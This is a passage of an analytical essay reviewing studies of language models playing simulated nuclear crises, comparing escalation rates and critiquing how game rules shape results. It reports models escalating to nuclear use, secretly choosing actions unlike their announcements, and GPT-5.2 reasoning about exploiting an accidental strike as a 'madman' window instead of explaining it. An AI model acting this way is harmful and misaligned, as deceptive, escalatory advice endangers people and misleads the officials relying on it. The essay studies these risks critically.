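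None of the five models showed significant de-escalation over time in any scenario, and all of them built up their armed forces. Escalation often jumped suddenly, by more than half in a single turn in some runs. In the neutral scenario GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. (The paper calls this an increase of 256%, but it is 156%.)

GPT-3.5 launched an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per game in the neutral scenario. These made up only 0.21% of its actions because the eight nations take hundreds of actions in two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, averaged about 20 per game and gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one of them.

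No one would now choose these models to advise a general, so their scores are only of historical interest. The contrast between GPT-4 and the version without fine-tuning still matters because it shows that a developer's fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They had no human teams play the same game, so they could not say whether people would have done better.

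*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much more capable models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

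Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move, and 18% of the time after a limited nuclear strike or anything above it. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the escalation ladder; at most, they returned to their starting positions, in about 7% of choices.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate far more. It reached the level of limited nuclear use 17% of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight deadline games. The deadline games also had different scenarios, including one about a regime facing destruction, so Payne cannot say how much of the change came from the deadline itself.

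### How much the rules produced

The result that drew the most attention was tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That figure is probably a little too high, because Payne counts every step from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. In three cases, a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

More important, the game rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the higher step, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A player that conceded while its rival did not would lose territory, so conceding was nearly always a bad move for anyone trying to win. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence about their character.

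Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, each leader was told that the other was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose an all-out nuclear attack in that scenario, the only time any model did so.

The other two all-out nuclear wars were accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level step, the game had a 5–15% chance of raising it by up to three steps and no chance of lowering it. The LessWrong forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* correctly points out that both of the final choices Payne's table attributes to GPT-5.2 came from this rule, not from the model. Payne says the same in the text. But the post counts 46 accidents, and the players made about 650 choices, so accidents can't explain most of the escalation.

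The rules also did not force anyone to escalate. In an open-ended game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The best newer test of the rules is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They let models set their own aims in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and describe their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The models avoided war, and did so again when the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

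League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, not the models, cause the escalation. They describe this as a hypothesis because they ran each version only a few times and changed two things at once compared with Payne. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to settle it.

Even if they are right, that would not be very reassuring, because military software nearly always has an objective set by someone else, and "settle this on our terms" is roughly what governments want in a crisis.

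Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a rival explanation, that models learn from writing full of deterrence theory and short on examples of de-escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offers some support for the idea that training matters. Nine models faced a single decision in a board game where launching a nuclear weapon at a defenceless rival always won. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The rules and rewards were the same in both languages, so they cannot account for the difference. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language.

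In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used written scenarios instead of a game. They asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording to collect about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, but nuclear threats in 8–22%. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

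GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare the rules while keeping the model the same.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move, no retaliation, launching always wins | A nuclear launch in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Many turns against a nuclear-armed rival, with ground to gain by escalating | Limited nuclear use or a higher step in 64% of games, but never all-out nuclear war |
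| Jensen and colleagues | A multiple-choice question with nothing to win | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers on escalation |

The percentages count different things (runs, games and answers), but that alone cannot explain such large differences. A figure for how often a model "uses nuclear weapons" means little without a description of the game.

### From a chatbot's advice to a missile's target

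Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." Payne worries instead about the advice that language models give. Armed forces already use these models to support decisions, and the American targeting system Maven included one during the Iran war.

The rate at which Gemini threatened cities in simulation is no guide to how often a missile picking one ship out of 40 would mistake a tanker for a carrier. The missile selects a target without weighing reputation or the state of a crisis. Engineers would have to measure its error rate with real sensors, at sea, against decoys.

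The findings about language models matter earlier in the kill chain, where officers planning a strike on a moving carrier always face a deadline. If a model's advice becomes much more aggressive when time is short, as GPT-5.2's play seemed to, staff would get the worst advice when they had the least time to question it. There is still little evidence that models behave this way.

The evidence of inconsistency is much stronger. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident answer and no sign that other runs differed. Asking five times would reveal the inconsistency with little effort, but it would not reveal an error that the model makes every time.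 Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

Payne's accident rule has faults, but it resembles a stray missile in one respect, because only the player whose move had gone wrong knew that it was an accident. Some models considered exploiting this instead of explaining the accident. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, which gave GPT-5.2 a "madman" window. A government whose missile had hit the wrong ship might be tempted to do the same, which gives its rival one more reason to doubt even a truthful explanation.

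RAND's finding about speed applies most directly to autonomous strikes, but it comes from a single game. The experts in the misfire experiment faced a real dilemma about an AI weapon, but they all played the Americans, who knew that their own weapon had failed. A more useful game would have one team's weapon misfire and cause casualties on another team's side, then delay or garble the messages between the two teams.
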